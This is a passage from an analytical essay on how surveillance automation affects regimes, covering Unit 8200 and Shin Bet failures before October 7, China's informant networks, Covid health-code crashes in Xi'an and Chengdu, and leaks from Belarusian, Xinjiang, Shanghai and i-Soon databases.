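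The change in staffing is clearer at Unit 8200. According to a Washington Post investigation, 60% of its personnel worked in engineering and technology by October 2023, twice the share of a decade earlier. Misbar's *Investigation uncovers decade-long use of Israel's secretive AI system in Gaza attacks* (2025) notes that the Post had three sources for the restructuring but only one for the 60% figure.

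Former officers point out that Bar and his predecessor, Nadav Argaman, both rose through special operations rather than through running agents. The Post reported that commanders at Unit 8200 removed leaders who resisted AI. The Shin Bet complaints come largely from people who spent their careers running agents and may overrate the value of that work.

There is better evidence that skills declined. The army's own inquiry found that both researchers and collectors had become less familiar with Hamas's "culture, religion, language, and history". Roni Numa, a retired general whom the army appointed to investigate its handling of Jericho Wall, said he was shocked that serious people in the units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic (Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026)). Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, which summarises the Post's findings,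 reports that Hamas members used "watermelon" as a code word for a bomb, and that the software had difficulty telling those conversations from ones about fruit.

An Arabic listener at Unit 8200 interprets what devices collect, so he isn't a human source in the usual sense. But losing him matters for a similar reason, because he might notice from the speakers' voices that their talk of fruit is about something else.

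Former officials told the Post that reports to commanders often didn't show whether information came from a person or from AI. Two former senior officers thought the unit's focus on technology had made it harder for analysts to get warnings to the top. Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that the army's intelligence inquiry found an "illusion of certainty". But the inquiry blamed the research division's methods and culture, and such certainty can arise without AI.

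Israel lost its access to Gaza before it bought much of the technology. It withdrew its settlers and soldiers in 2005. Gazan workers largely stopped entering Israel, which removed the easiest way to meet recruits, and Hamas executed suspected collaborators in public. Ynet's *The policy that turned Hamas into a monster, the eroded deterrence* reports that, according to the Shin Bet's own inquiry, a failed operation in 2018 lastingly damaged the agent network and new sensors did not make up for the loss. By 2019 Hamas had a surveillance network around the whole border. On this account, the Shin Bet bought devices because it lacked agents.

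The damage from 2018 is disputed. JCFA's *The exposure of Israel's intelligence collection in Gaza actually undermines Hamas*, a think-tank analysis of material that Hamas released after the failed operation, concluded that collaborators were still giving Israel high-quality intelligence.

The border informers are the best evidence that the Shin Bet gave up sources it could have kept. Former officers described people living along the fence who could spot fighters gathering behind the first row of houses, where the army's observers couldn't see. In 2018 the agency cut its geographical divisions in Gaza to two and created new divisions for subjects such as rockets. One former officer said that, to the best of his knowledge, it then "fired everyone" along the fence. If he is right, Israel lost at least these informers through its own reorganisation.

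### The people who did warn

A committee of experts led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries in 2025 and rejected the idea that Israel had too little intelligence. It found that army units had held high-quality information that could have prompted an alert if anyone had analysed it professionally, according to Israel National News. Clément Renault, a researcher at a French defence ministry institute, took the same view in a 2025 study, which Al Jazeera's *عيون إسرائيل العمياء* describes.

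Some of the warnings came from junior staff. The committee acknowledged that the young women who watched the border on screens had seen signs of Hamas activity well before the attack. The Israeli journalist Yossi Melman said that commanders had ordered them to describe what was on the screen and leave out their interpretation (Stanford CDDRL's *Yossi Melman on Israeli Intelligence*). Their interpretation was the one thing they could add to the cameras, and the order wasted it. A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known as V, also warned senior officers that Hamas's plan was no longer just on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary.

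These people worked with cameras and intercepts, so their warnings are evidence against the claim that devices had left Israel blind. The warnings fit the last step of atrophy better, because commanders did discount what people told them. But the commanders did so because they believed that Hamas wanted calm and preferred governing Gaza to fighting a war, not because they trusted a computer's judgement over a person's. They explained away both the data and the people who contradicted them.

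Intelligence services made this mistake long before AI. The army's inquiry compared the 2023 failure to Pearl Harbor and to the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. In 1973, an agent close to Egypt's leadership warned the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, the night before the attack. The warning came too late to prevent the surprise, but Israel's leaders learned from it what Egypt intended. No source gave them such a warning in 2023.

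The inquiries are not fully reliable. One stated that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, even at the lowest level, which is hard to reconcile with the Turgeman committee's findings. The committee judged only nine of the 25 inquiries thorough, according to Ynet. Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack.

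On present evidence, false assumptions were the main cause of the October 7 failure, and the shortage of good agents made those assumptions harder to overturn. Technology probably contributed less to the shortage than Hamas and the closed border did. Even so, Israel is trying to rebuild lost expertise. Unit 8200 has reportedly sought more Arabic-speaking analysts, and the Shin Bet plans a school of Islamic studies, partly because of a gap that opened as its technical abilities grew, according to Walla's *על רקע תחקירי 7 באוקטובר* (2026).

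### A closed territory and a police state

In Gaza, the Shin Bet was watching an armed enemy across a border it couldn't safely cross. A regime that watches its own people can send officers into any town, and it already has police, party members and employers there. If such a regime lost its informers, a closed border couldn't be the reason, so the loss would be better evidence than Gaza that surveillance technology crowds out human sources.

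Domestic surveillance has the same problem of interpretation. Hamas's leaders appeared to care about work permits and calm, and Israeli officials took that for contentment. Citizens who praise the government out of fear can mislead their rulers in the same way, whether officials read the praise in a database or hear it from an informer. A domestic service also faces the same temptation to cut sources who rarely report anything. An informer in Wen's depot may report nothing useful for ten years and then be the only source who knows about the strike.

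### China's informants

China has gone furthest with automated surveillance, yet the political scientist Minxin Pei found little sign that its domestic human sources had declined. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), he argued that the Communist Party's control rests mainly on its organisation, especially local police and their networks of informants, and that technology adds to these people's work without replacing them. He estimated that about 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or roughly 10 to 15 million people, serve as informants. The upper figure is close to the share in East Germany in 1989, when the secret police had about one informer for every 90 citizens.

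Pei extrapolated from scattered local documents, so the total is uncertain, and a headcount doesn't show how many informants report anything useful. We can also learn little about the newest AI from his figures. But recent events fit his account. Police used informants as well as phones and cameras to trace the White Paper protesters in 2022, and the campaign in Xinjiang relied on 200,000 officials visiting households.

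There is some evidence that automation is replacing labour elsewhere in the system. Prosecutors handle certain cases faster with software, and the town of Zhangjiang promised in a 2023 tender that its new platform would end manual monitoring, though this referred to people watching screens, not informers. But censorship companies were still advertising for reviewers in 2025. Nobody has published figures over time that would show whether police have recruited fewer informants since they installed the cameras.

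Technology can even increase the number of informers. Reporting an unveiled woman through Iran's Nazer app takes less effort than visiting a police station. But the app collects only what a roadside camera could record, not what a neighbour knows about the woman.

A service can also keep its human sources but stop believing them. In Xinjiang, Parida Qabylqai's boss at the hospital disregarded what he knew about her after he saw her name on the police platform. He still worked there and knew her, so counting staff or informers would not have shown that his judgement no longer mattered.

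## Automation that breaks in a crisis

A police force can neglect its informers for years without noticing the loss, because in quiet times its devices are usually right. A control system is brittle if it works well in ordinary times but fails suddenly outside them. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that regimes become more brittle when they replace human judgement with rigid digital thresholds. China's health codes, the phone software that determined who could move about during the Covid pandemic, are a test of this claim because they broke down in public several times.

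### Why the failure is sudden

Crises cause an extreme form of distribution shift, because almost everyone changes their behaviour on the same day. Suppose police software flags residents whose movements depart from their usual routine. In a city of a million people, it might flag 1,000 on an ordinary Tuesday. Then a strike stops the buses, and 300,000 people walk to work or stay at home. The same software flags them all. Yang found that models used to censor posts also lose accuracy in political crises.

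The flags then overload the people who must check them. At half a day per check, Tuesday's list is a quarter of a day's work for a force of 2,000 officers, and the strike's list is 75 days' work.

A gate can become overloaded with little warning. Suppose it can check 100 people a minute on average, and people arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time someone spends at the gate is 1/(100 − *a*) minutes, where *a* is the number of arrivals per minute. That is about a second when 50 people arrive each minute and six seconds at 90, so a manager watching arrivals rise between those levels would see no reason to worry. But at 99 the average is a full minute, and at 110 the queue keeps growing, reaching about 600 people after an hour.

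Officers in a hurry are also more likely to follow a wrong output. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine over other evidence, including what they can see themselves. It can lead an officer to arrest a harmless man because the software flagged him, or to ignore a crowd because no alarm has sounded. This bias is hard to distinguish from fear. Parida Qabylqai's boss in Xinjiang, for example, may have believed the police platform that listed her or only been afraid to contradict it.

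Finally, the staff may no longer know how to do the work themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants, where engineers automate the routine work and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. The operator has to step in when something unusual has happened and the job is hardest, and he is out of practice. A constable who has spent five years acting on alerts would have the same trouble if he had to work out for himself who was leading a crowd. Regular drills would help, but they use up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

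The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, explained how small faults become large ones. Perrow called a system tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the one before, with no slack between them. A university is loosely coupled, because a class can meet next week if the lecturer falls ill. In a chemical plant, a blocked valve may affect the next tank within minutes. Perrow argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in a tightly coupled system that is also so complex that its parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, however careful the staff are. Police work in 1980 was loosely coupled because it relied on paper files, and losing a file delayed only one case.

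### A colour that opened doors

Shenzhen released the first health code on 9 February 2020, and almost every Chinese city had one by the end of March, according to *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu, 2021), which draws on 38 interviews, technical documents and press reports. Users typed in their identity number, recent journeys, contacts and symptoms, and the software used this and other data to assign them a colour. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that green let them go anywhere, yellow meant seven days of quarantine and red meant 14, and that the app also shared their location with the police. At the entrances to shops, offices and housing estates, inspectors checked people's phones and either let them in or turned them away.

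This took a lot of human work. One community worker told Liu that she had to put up iron fences around her old housing estate to make residents pass her checkpoint, but they kept breaking the fences or jumping over them. The codes also assumed that everyone had a smartphone, although in 2019 only 897 million of China's 1.4 billion people had phones that could go online.

Most cities ran their own systems, so there was no single national program to fail. But the parts of each city's system depended closely on one another. Once a city required recent tests, a laboratory's result had to reach a database and then a phone before the phone's owner could catch a train.

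The codes also made mistakes from the start. The South China Morning Post's *How big data is dividing the public in China's coronavirus fight* reported that Hangzhou's system gave some residents the wrong colour, and that the city admitted its algorithm wasn't perfect. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite a Chinese news report from March 2020 about people who had to quarantine because the phone company China Mobile got their location wrong. *Digital geographies of the bug* (Yu, Brady and Zhao, 2022) examined users' complaints on a question-and-answer website and found that other errors arose where one city's or province's system interacted with another's.

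These wrong codes resembled the false positives of police software, but they were easier to discover. A person with a red code could take a test to show that he wasn't infected, even if officials were slow to accept it. Wen has no similar way to show that he isn't planning a strike.

### Crashes in Xi'an and Chengdu

Hangzhou's health code stopped working for half an hour on 6 May 2020. Yu and colleagues describe stations filling with people who couldn't travel, and airline passengers repeatedly refreshing their phones at the boarding gates.

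A much longer crash hit Xi'an, a city of about 12 million people, during an outbreak in December 2021. On a Sunday evening, the government ordered residents to show a negative test from the past 48 hours before entering public places, including their workplaces. Tens of thousands queued for tests that night in freezing weather. The next morning the app that held their results crashed, so they couldn't take public transport or go to work. Sixth Tone's *Xi’an Residents Report Health App Crashes Amid Virus Surge* (2021) quotes a resident who saw underground staff photographing identity cards instead, which left people waiting for hours. The head of the city's data bureau advised the public not to open the code unless they had to, and one Weibo user replied that people only opened it when asked.

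The engineers increased the capacity of Xi'an's Covid-19 app to 40,000 queries a second, but it crashed again on 4 January 2022 and took about two hours to repair, according to TMTPost's *Behind the Collapse of Xi'an Covid-19 App*. If 12 million people each opened the app once over two days, at an even rate, it would receive only about 70 visits a second. But people open it when they leave for work. Suppose half of them do so within one hour, and each visit needs ten database queries. The app then receives nearly 17,000 queries a second. If the pages load slowly and everyone tries three times, that rises to 50,000 a second and the app fails, although the number of people using it hasn't changed.

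Residents complained that they couldn't leave home to get a test, because they needed a working code to go out. The crash also made it harder for people to get hospital care, The Japan Times (2022) reported. The city suspended its data chief the next day.

All accounts describe a system that failed under heavy traffic, but the cause is disputed. The authorities said that traffic had reached ten times its level before the outbreak and that a firewall had then started blocking requests. A security expert told TMTPost that the real cause was the app's design. Another anonymous source blamed Alibaba Cloud, which supplied the underlying computing, but the company denied any error. Nearly ten companies had worked on the project, which probably made the fault harder to find.

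Chengdu locked down its 21 million residents on 1 September 2022 and started testing all of them for Covid-19. That night people were already complaining online that the system for registering tests had collapsed, according to What's on Weibo. The city introduced a new system the next day, and it crashed the same evening. Residents queued for hours in the rain before going home untested. The reports don't mention a crash of the health code itself.

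Neusoft, which supplied Chengdu's software, blamed a "network malfunction" (ABC 17 News, *Chinese cities rush to lockdown in show of loyalty to Xi’s ‘zero-Covid’*). The city blamed an unexpected rush of tests (Zhang, *Locked-down Chinese city apologises after mandatory Covid testing system crashes*), which is an odd explanation because it had just ordered everyone to get tested. Neusoft's Chinese name is Dongruan, and a Xi'an company of that name supplied software and maintenance for the platform behind Xi'an's app. The two cities may therefore have used the same supplier, but nobody has shown that their systems had the same fault.

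When a checkpoint's software stops, officials must either hold everyone back or relax the rule. Xi'an mostly held people back. Chengdu relaxed its rule the next day, accepting tests from the past 48 hours instead of 24, and let pupils with no result from the night of the crash enrol at school (Huang, 2022, *Issues resolved after crash of testing system*). A complete crash therefore pushes the threshold to one extreme, where the checkpoint either treats every healthy person as a risk or lets every infected person through.

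### Red codes for bank customers

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped paying out cash after a shareholder fled. Depositors went to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their savings, and in June their health codes turned red. According to the official findings, reported in China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, a department head in the city's epidemic command centre and his deputy made the decision. They had two other officials and a manager at the city's big-data company set the depositors' codes to turn red when scanned in Henan. The order affected 1,317 depositors, of whom only 446 were in Zhengzhou, according to Sixth Tone.

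The software worked as the five officials intended, and the inspectors at the gates enforced the result. An inspector who saw a red screen couldn't tell whether the man in front of him was infected or had frozen savings, so it made no difference whether he trusted the screen or merely obeyed it. In 1980 the same officials would have had to tell the guards whom to stop, and some guards would have asked why.

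Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that Zhengzhou punished the five officials for changing the health codes "without authorization". The National Health Commission said local governments must never change codes except for epidemic control, according to Global Times' *Changing people's health codes for reasons other than epidemic control forbidden* (2022). Feng's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (2022) reports that some depositors' codes turned red again two weeks later. Depositors still protested in Zhengzhou that July, and police and hired men beat them, according to Thornton.

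The red codes may have kept some depositors away, but they didn't prevent the protest. They also gave everyone else a reason to doubt that a red code was about the virus.

### Did threshold whiplash end zero-Covid?

Anastasopoulos and Lian use the end of zero-Covid, China's policy of stamping out every outbreak, as their main example of threshold whiplash. They argue that rigid cut-offs trapped harmless people, that their anger spilled over into the White Paper protests, and that the government then abruptly loosened its controls. The order of events in 2022 only partly fits this account.

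| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16–22 October | The Communist Party congress gives Xi Jinping a third term |
| 10–11 November | The leadership approves and publishes "Twenty Measures" that relax some controls |
| 24 November | A fire in a locked-down building in Urumqi kills at least ten people |
| 26–27 November | Protests spread across the country |
| 30 November | The vice-premier in charge of the pandemic speaks of a "new situation" |
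| 7 December | "Ten Measures" remove most of the remaining controls |

The government began relaxing zero-Covid two weeks before the protests. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, attributes the reversal mainly to the Omicron variant and the cost of fighting it. Reported infections averaged more than 4,000 a day by the end of November, despite the controls. Government health spending rose by nearly 18% in 2022, and Pei estimates that zero-Covid accounted for about $33 billion of the increase. Xi also had less political reason to keep the policy once the congress was over. Pei thinks the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one, probably at an emergency meeting on 27 November, though he infers the meeting from indirect clues.

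Omicron also overloaded the controls. If officials restrict 200 people for a week for every case they find, ten cases a day keep 14,000 people under restriction at any time. Under the same rule, 4,000 cases a day keep 5.6 million people under restriction. Shanghai had been China's model of precise control until March 2022, when it tried to contain Omicron with 48-hour restrictions and mass testing in particular neighbourhoods. These failed, and the city went into a two-month lockdown.

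Other researchers emphasise exhausted or confused local officials. ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* summarises two such accounts. Zhuoran Li argued that local governments read Beijing's vague signals as permission to reopen and did so faster than Beijing intended. The political scientist Deborah Seligsohn thought the system was collapsing because testing no longer caught people in time. Thornton describes the opposite reaction in mid-November, when several cities returned to lockdowns because they didn't trust the new measures. By May the authorities had already disciplined more than 4,000 local officials over outbreaks. Officials' fear of punishment explains these policy swings better than any software setting does.

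Analysts also disagree about how much the protests mattered. Xu (2023), in *China's Changing COVID-19 Policies*, calls them small and scattered and attributes the change mainly to businesses and officials turning against the policy. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Party School newspaper, told the South China Morning Post that they were a major reason the leadership moved faster. Pei's view fits the dates best, since the easing came before the protests and the sudden exit came just after them.

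There is little evidence that the health codes themselves fuelled the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that banners hung on a Beijing bridge in October attacked "the surveillance state". But the text Thornton quotes doesn't mention codes or cameras. It objects to Covid tests, lockdowns and lies, and calls for a vote. The protests began after the Urumqi fire, when people blamed sealed doors and parked cars that blocked the fire engines.

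The case is also a poor match for the calibration dilemma, which depends on real threats being rare. Zero-Covid became unworkable when infections became common. Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that the government kept hunting for protesters while it dropped the health controls. The reversal of a health policy is therefore weak evidence that whiplash is a law of political surveillance.

The Chinese government may have better evidence. Since March 2022, major platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator and update them after changes. If officials keep similar records for censorship software, the records would show whether thresholds tighten before sensitive anniversaries and loosen after complaints.

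The health codes are good evidence of overload and tight coupling because several systems failed under heavy traffic, and the public could see it happen. People outside the police might never have heard about a similar crash in a police database. But the codes were closer to databases with rules than to machine learning, so their crashes don't show how a trained model behaves in a crisis. They are also poor evidence of lost skill, because they hadn't existed long enough for people to lose the ability to check identity cards.

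### Working without the software

An unforeseen event can also overwhelm a control system run by people without computers. On 9 November 1989 an East German spokesman announced by mistake that citizens could leave the country immediately, and thousands went to the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of passport checks, telephoned his superiors repeatedly but got no useful orders. He first let out some of the loudest people and stamped their passports so that they couldn't come back. When the crowd kept growing, he opened the gate at about 11:30 p.m.

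A sudden technical failure can do less damage to a regime than officers who no longer know whom to obey. Xi'an's app failed for the whole city at once, but engineers repaired it within a day. The Berlin crossings opened one by one over several hours, and East Germany never regained control of its border.

Regimes can also fall back on manual methods. Xi'an's metro staff photographed identity cards, and Shanghai brought in 38,000 health workers from other provinces. Borrowing staff works when one city needs help, but by November 2022 too many cities needed it at once.

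A regime can also survive the failure of its tools by falling back on violence. Violence was enough to beat back the depositors in Zhengzhou, and Iran's government used it on a far larger scale in January 2026. Pei likewise thinks the Communist Party could have crushed the November protests quickly. But violence replaces only the part of the system that keeps people off the streets, not the parts that identify who is infected or who organised a march.

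There is little public evidence on how language-model assistants perform when police use them in an emergency. They should handle an unfamiliar event better than a keyword filter, but they could still fail if every officer in a city queried them in the same hour. They may also worsen automation bias, since a tired commander is less likely to doubt a fluent summary of a chaotic night than a bare score.

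A manual fallback also needs staff on site. Inspectors checked health codes at almost every entrance, so when an app crashed, someone could at least look at an identity card. A city that replaced its inspectors with face-recognition gates would save on wages in ordinary years, but nobody would be there to check people when the software failed.

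## Dependence on a small technical staff

A city that replaces its inspectors with face-recognition gates has fewer people to keep loyal, but each of them can do more damage. An inspector could let a friend through the entrance he guarded, while an engineer who maintains the gates could open all of them or copy the record of everyone who has passed through.

Automation reduces the number of people whose obedience a regime needs, but each remaining person can copy, destroy or switch off more. Copying records exposes the regime's informers and methods, but the regime still has the originals. Destroying the records or switching off the system could do the regime more immediate harm, especially during an uprising.

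### Ninety thousand officers or two hundred administrators

Suppose one employee in 1,000 turns against the regime each year, independently of the others. A police force of 90,000 officers will have about 90 defectors a year, and if each exposes the 50 files he handles, the force loses about 4,500 files. A second force keeps 10 million files in one archive, and any of its 200 administrators can copy all of them.

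| | 90,000 officers | 200 administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Files each person can expose | 50 | 10 million |
| Chance of no defector in a given year | practically zero | 82% |
| Chance of at least one defector in ten years | practically certain | 86% |
| Average loss per year | 4,500 files | about 1.8 million files |

Over ten years the regime will probably lose the whole archive in a single leak, and its average loss is about 400 times that of the first force. The administrators look much safer in most years because nothing leaks.

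Limiting what each administrator can access helps much more than better vetting. If vetting cut the defection rate among administrators to one in 10,000, the chance of losing the archive within ten years would still be about 18%. If each administrator could copy only 50,000 files, the average loss would fall to about 10,000 files a year. Software can still combine records that no single employee can read, but someone has to design and maintain those limits.

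The example wrongly treats every file as equally harmful. One officer with the name of the informer in Wen's depot can do more damage than an administrator with a million parking fines. Defections aren't independent either, since an event that disgusts one employee may disgust several.

Secret police had disloyal staff long before computers. Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist for the KGB, the Soviet security service, spent about twelve years copying files by hand and brought his notes to Britain in 1992. A digital archive of 10 million files, at 100 kilobytes each, would take up one terabyte, and an administrator could copy it to a pocket-sized drive in about three hours.

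### Who let the files out

A regime can lose its files through a disloyal employee, an outside hacker or carelessness, and loyalty checks can stop only the employee. Five large leaks are often cited as signs that high-tech surveillance is fragile, but the evidence about who caused them is stronger for some than for others.

| Leak | Who acted | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian Interior Ministry, 2021 | Outside hackers | The hackers took responsibility, and journalists confirmed part of the data |
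| Xinjiang Police Files, 2022 | One outside hacker | The files are well authenticated, but the account of the hack is the hacker's own |
| Shanghai police database, 2022 | Careless staff or contractors, then an unknown seller | The missing login is well documented, but the number of people affected is not |
| i-Soon, 2024 | Probably an employee | Several analysts suspect this, but nobody has proved it |
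| Geedge Networks, 2025 | Unknown | Researchers have studied the files, but nobody has publicly established how they got out |

The Cyber Partisans, a group of Belarusian hackers, want to overthrow President Alexander Lukashenko, who claimed victory in a disputed election in 2020 and then crushed the protests. One of them told Gallagher (2022), in *Belarus's New Revolutionaries*, that the group had about 60 members, of whom only about ten did any hacking. CEPA's *Lukashenka's Secrets Not So Secret Anymore* reports that in 2021 they took recordings of tapped phone calls, ten years of emergency calls that identified people who had informed on their neighbours and colleagues, and the passport database, which had a restricted section on employees of the Belarusian KGB. Belarusian journalists confirmed that the database was genuine.

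ByPol, a group of former Belarusian police officers, then helped the hackers interpret and authenticate the files. Its members had already left their jobs, so their help doesn't show that serving staff gave the hackers access.

The Xinjiang Police Files came from police computers in two counties. Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, reports that a stranger hacked the computers, decrypted some of the material and sent him the files without conditions. They include spreadsheets with personal details of about 286,000 people, nearly the whole population of one county. Zenz checked the files against earlier leaks, satellite images and the data that cameras attach to photographs. He conceded that a forger could build fakes from published documents, but argued that only the Chinese government could have produced so much private material. A group of 13 news organisations also made its own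 checks.

Zenz lists earlier leaks that came from anonymous sources in Xinjiang, including the China Cables, the Karakax List and the Xinjiang Papers, a set of secret speeches and policy documents. The Cables consist of five documents, the Karakax List is a single spreadsheet, and the published Papers contain 11 files, so people could have smuggled them out on paper. The police database of Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, was far larger, with about 250 million entries, and Zenz could not tell whether an insider had leaked it or an outsider had hacked it.

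Carelessness is the best-proven cause. The Shanghai police kept a database online that anyone with its address could open without a password. It had been open for more than a year, according to a scanning service cited in Hmaidi and Arcesati's *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection*. Somebody wiped it and left a ransom note. Global Voices' *Possible police database breach exposes at least 1 billion citizens' personal data* (2022) reported that in June 2022 a seller called ChinaDan offered almost 24 terabytes of data, supposedly on a billion people, for 10 bitcoins, or about $200,000. Journalists telephoned people in a sample of the data and found their details accurate, but nobody has verified the figure of a billion people.

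Hmaidi argues in *Chinese public databases leaks reveal growing dissatisfaction with authorities* that calling this leak a hack is misleading because there was no security to break through. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes a later lapse, in which a researcher using the name NetAskari found a Chinese police platform for tracking foreigners on an unsecured web dashboard that included a tab for journalists' files.

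i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacks for Chinese police and intelligence agencies, is the likeliest case of a disloyal employee. In February 2024 more than 500 of its documents appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes chats in which staff complained of long hours and low pay. Two China analysts concluded that one of them had leaked the files, partly because somebody had registered the email account behind the leak a month earlier. But another researcher's list of suspects in Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak* also includes a rival contractor and a foreign intelligence agency, although he too thought a vengeful former employee most likely.

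None of the five leaks is a proven case of an administrator turning against the regime. The people inside Xinjiang who leaked for political reasons released a few documents. The huge losses that the worked example predicts came mainly from outsiders or unidentified sources. A central archive is therefore a danger to the regime whether an insider or an outsider gets into it. The small staff matters because a regime with few capable engineers will struggle to secure the data it has collected. The Cyber Partisans told New Eastern Europe (2025) that their enemies suffer from "a shortage of skilled professionals", though hackers have a reason to describe their target as incompetent.

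### What the leaks cost

The damage was most visible in Belarus, where many Interior Ministry services, including car registration, were down from 8 to 16 July 2021. The ministry blamed a heatwave, and the hackers named their operation Heatwave in reply. Journalists used the passport data to show that the government had concealed more than 32,000 deaths during the pandemic. Opponents of the government also learned from the files what the police knew about them. DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime* reported that, according to the hackers, a database called "Street Riots" listed almost 39,000 people, mostly for taking part in the 2020 protests.

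A Ukrainian hacker told Current Time, a Russian-language broadcaster, that the leak had "completely compromised" KGB employees and that the backbone of the regime would no longer feel safe. The leak would be a serious loss for the regime if it made people stop informing or leave the service, but nobody has counted any who did.

In January 2022 the Cyber Partisans encrypted the files of the Belarusian railway, which Russia was using to move troops towards Ukraine. They demanded that the troops leave and that the government free some political prisoners. Neither happened, but a former railway employee told Gallagher that these attacks and ByPol's physical sabotage disrupted Russian military transport for a week in March. Lukashenko called cyberweapons "even more terrifying" than nuclear ones, but his government survived the attacks.

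In Xinjiang, the regime's response to exposure may have harmed it more than the embarrassment did. In October 2019, after Zenz had published research based on an earlier set of local files, the authorities ordered officials to move data to secure databases and offline computers, and to remove evidence of who was in detention. This helps keep the detentions secret, but officials in other counties can't consult records that are offline or deleted. A surveillance system is useful because many officers can search it, but each officer's access is another way the data could leak.

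The Shanghai leak hurt the people in the database more directly than it hurt the police. Officials censored discussion of the leak and neither confirmed nor denied it. They did fault Alibaba, whose cloud service hosted the data, although Hmaidi points out that the data's owner was responsible for securing it.

But the sample also showed outsiders how poor the records were. Of 250,000 people in it, 76% had no recorded ethnicity. The database stored dates in three formats and listed unknown ages as more than 100. An officer could easily look up Wen in such a database, but software could not easily use it to predict what he would do next. If citizens obey partly because they believe the state sees everything, revealing these flaws is damaging, which may be one reason the censors acted so quickly.

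i-Soon shrank and moved offices but stayed in business, Tucker and Kang (2025), in *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*, reported. In March 2025 the Justice Department (2025) announced charges against eight of its employees and two Chinese police officers. It alleged that i-Soon had sold, or tried to sell, stolen data to at least 43 different police and intelligence bureaus. The announcement doesn't mention the leak, and the defendants remained at large. "To Chinese state agencies, a company like i-SOON is disposable," wrote Mei Danowski, one of the analysts who suspected an employee. A regime with many contractors can replace one that leaks, but so many customers also mean that one angry employee can expose the dealings of dozens of offices.

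The Geedge files showed that Geedge had exported censorship and surveillance systems, and they described how those systems flagged suspicious users. The files reportedly included source code, which could help developers of tools for evading censorship find weaknesses. Geedge's customers can update the software, so this advantage may not last.

Regimes lost money, secrets, some days of service and possibly some loyalty through these leaks, but none fell or gave up mass surveillance as a result. The leaks are better evidence about copying data than about destroying it, and none involved an administrator switching off a country's surveillance during an uprising.

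### Cameras turned against their owner

Stolen records can also help opponents watch the regime. The Cyber Partisans obtained 10 million passport and driving-licence photographs, which ByPol used to build its own face-recognition system. ByPol's former officers ran it on videos of police attacking protesters and on pictures of suspected spies. They also relied on human memory. When a suspected assassin turned up in Poland posing as a refugee, a former police chief recognised him from his years on the force.

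Live cameras could be more dangerous to a ruler than old photographs. A network that records every car in the capital also records those of ministers and their bodyguards, and anyone with access to the feed may learn their routes without following them.

Press reports have claimed that Israel used Iran's street cameras to gather intelligence in this way. This is plausible, since hackers exposed an Iranian video-surveillance program in 2023 and an intelligence agency has far greater resources. But the claim remains unproven, because outsiders have no leaked files to examine, as they do for Belarus and Xinjiang. The Cyber Partisans' claim to have broken into every speed and surveillance camera in Belarus and suspended 125,000 fines also lacks independent confirmation. Neither break-in would have needed a disloyal administrator, because hackers can directly attack a camera that is connected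 to the internet.

Old informer networks had a version of this weakness, since an enemy could recruit an informer and learn what he saw. But the enemy would have had to recruit thousands of informers to watch a whole city.

### Easier to vet, pay and watch

However, 200 administrators are much easier to control than 90,000 officers. A government could give every administrator a bonus of $50,000 a year for $10 million, while a $1,000 bonus for each officer would cost $90 million. It could also investigate the administrators' families thoroughly, forbid the administrators to travel and use software to monitor what they copy.

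This reply is weaker than it would be if only 200 people had access. Employees of the companies that build and host these systems can often reach the data too, and they may be neither well paid nor closely watched. A private company, Todes, built the Belarusian passport database, and Alibaba hosted Shanghai's police database. Even the police software in Xinjiang leaked partly through a contractor, Landasoft.

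China also has a thriving trade in state data. Hmaidi calls insiders who sell access to government databases one of the black market's main sources. Researchers at the security company SpyCloud told The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 1.11.25* (2025) that Chinese cybercrime depends much more than Russian or English-speaking cybercrime on people with lasting access to the data, often insiders. Most of these sellers presumably want money and don't mean to harm the Communist Party, so higher pay might deter some of them. But their trade shows that a powerful police state doesn't reliably catch people who misuse its files, and foreign spies can buy from the same market as swindlers.

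Pay also does less to keep technical staff who are angry at the government. Euronews (2021) describes how Belarusians with technical skills supported the 2020 protests with maps of strikes and lists of detainees. PandaDoc, a software start-up, raised money to help police officers pay the fines they owed for leaving their jobs. Regimes recruit their engineers from the same profession, and good engineers can often find work abroad, which makes it easier for them to refuse to work for the regime.

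Watching the administrators is also difficult because somebody has to run the software that watches them. The standard remedy is to require two people to approve any large copy of data, and to send the logs to an office that the administrators can't enter. If each person independently had a one in 1,000 chance of defecting in a given year, the chance of two particular people both defecting that year would be one in a million. These measures are a good defence against a lone defector, but they work less well if the two approvers are friends, and they don't protect a server that somebody forgot to lock.

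### If AI replaces the administrators too

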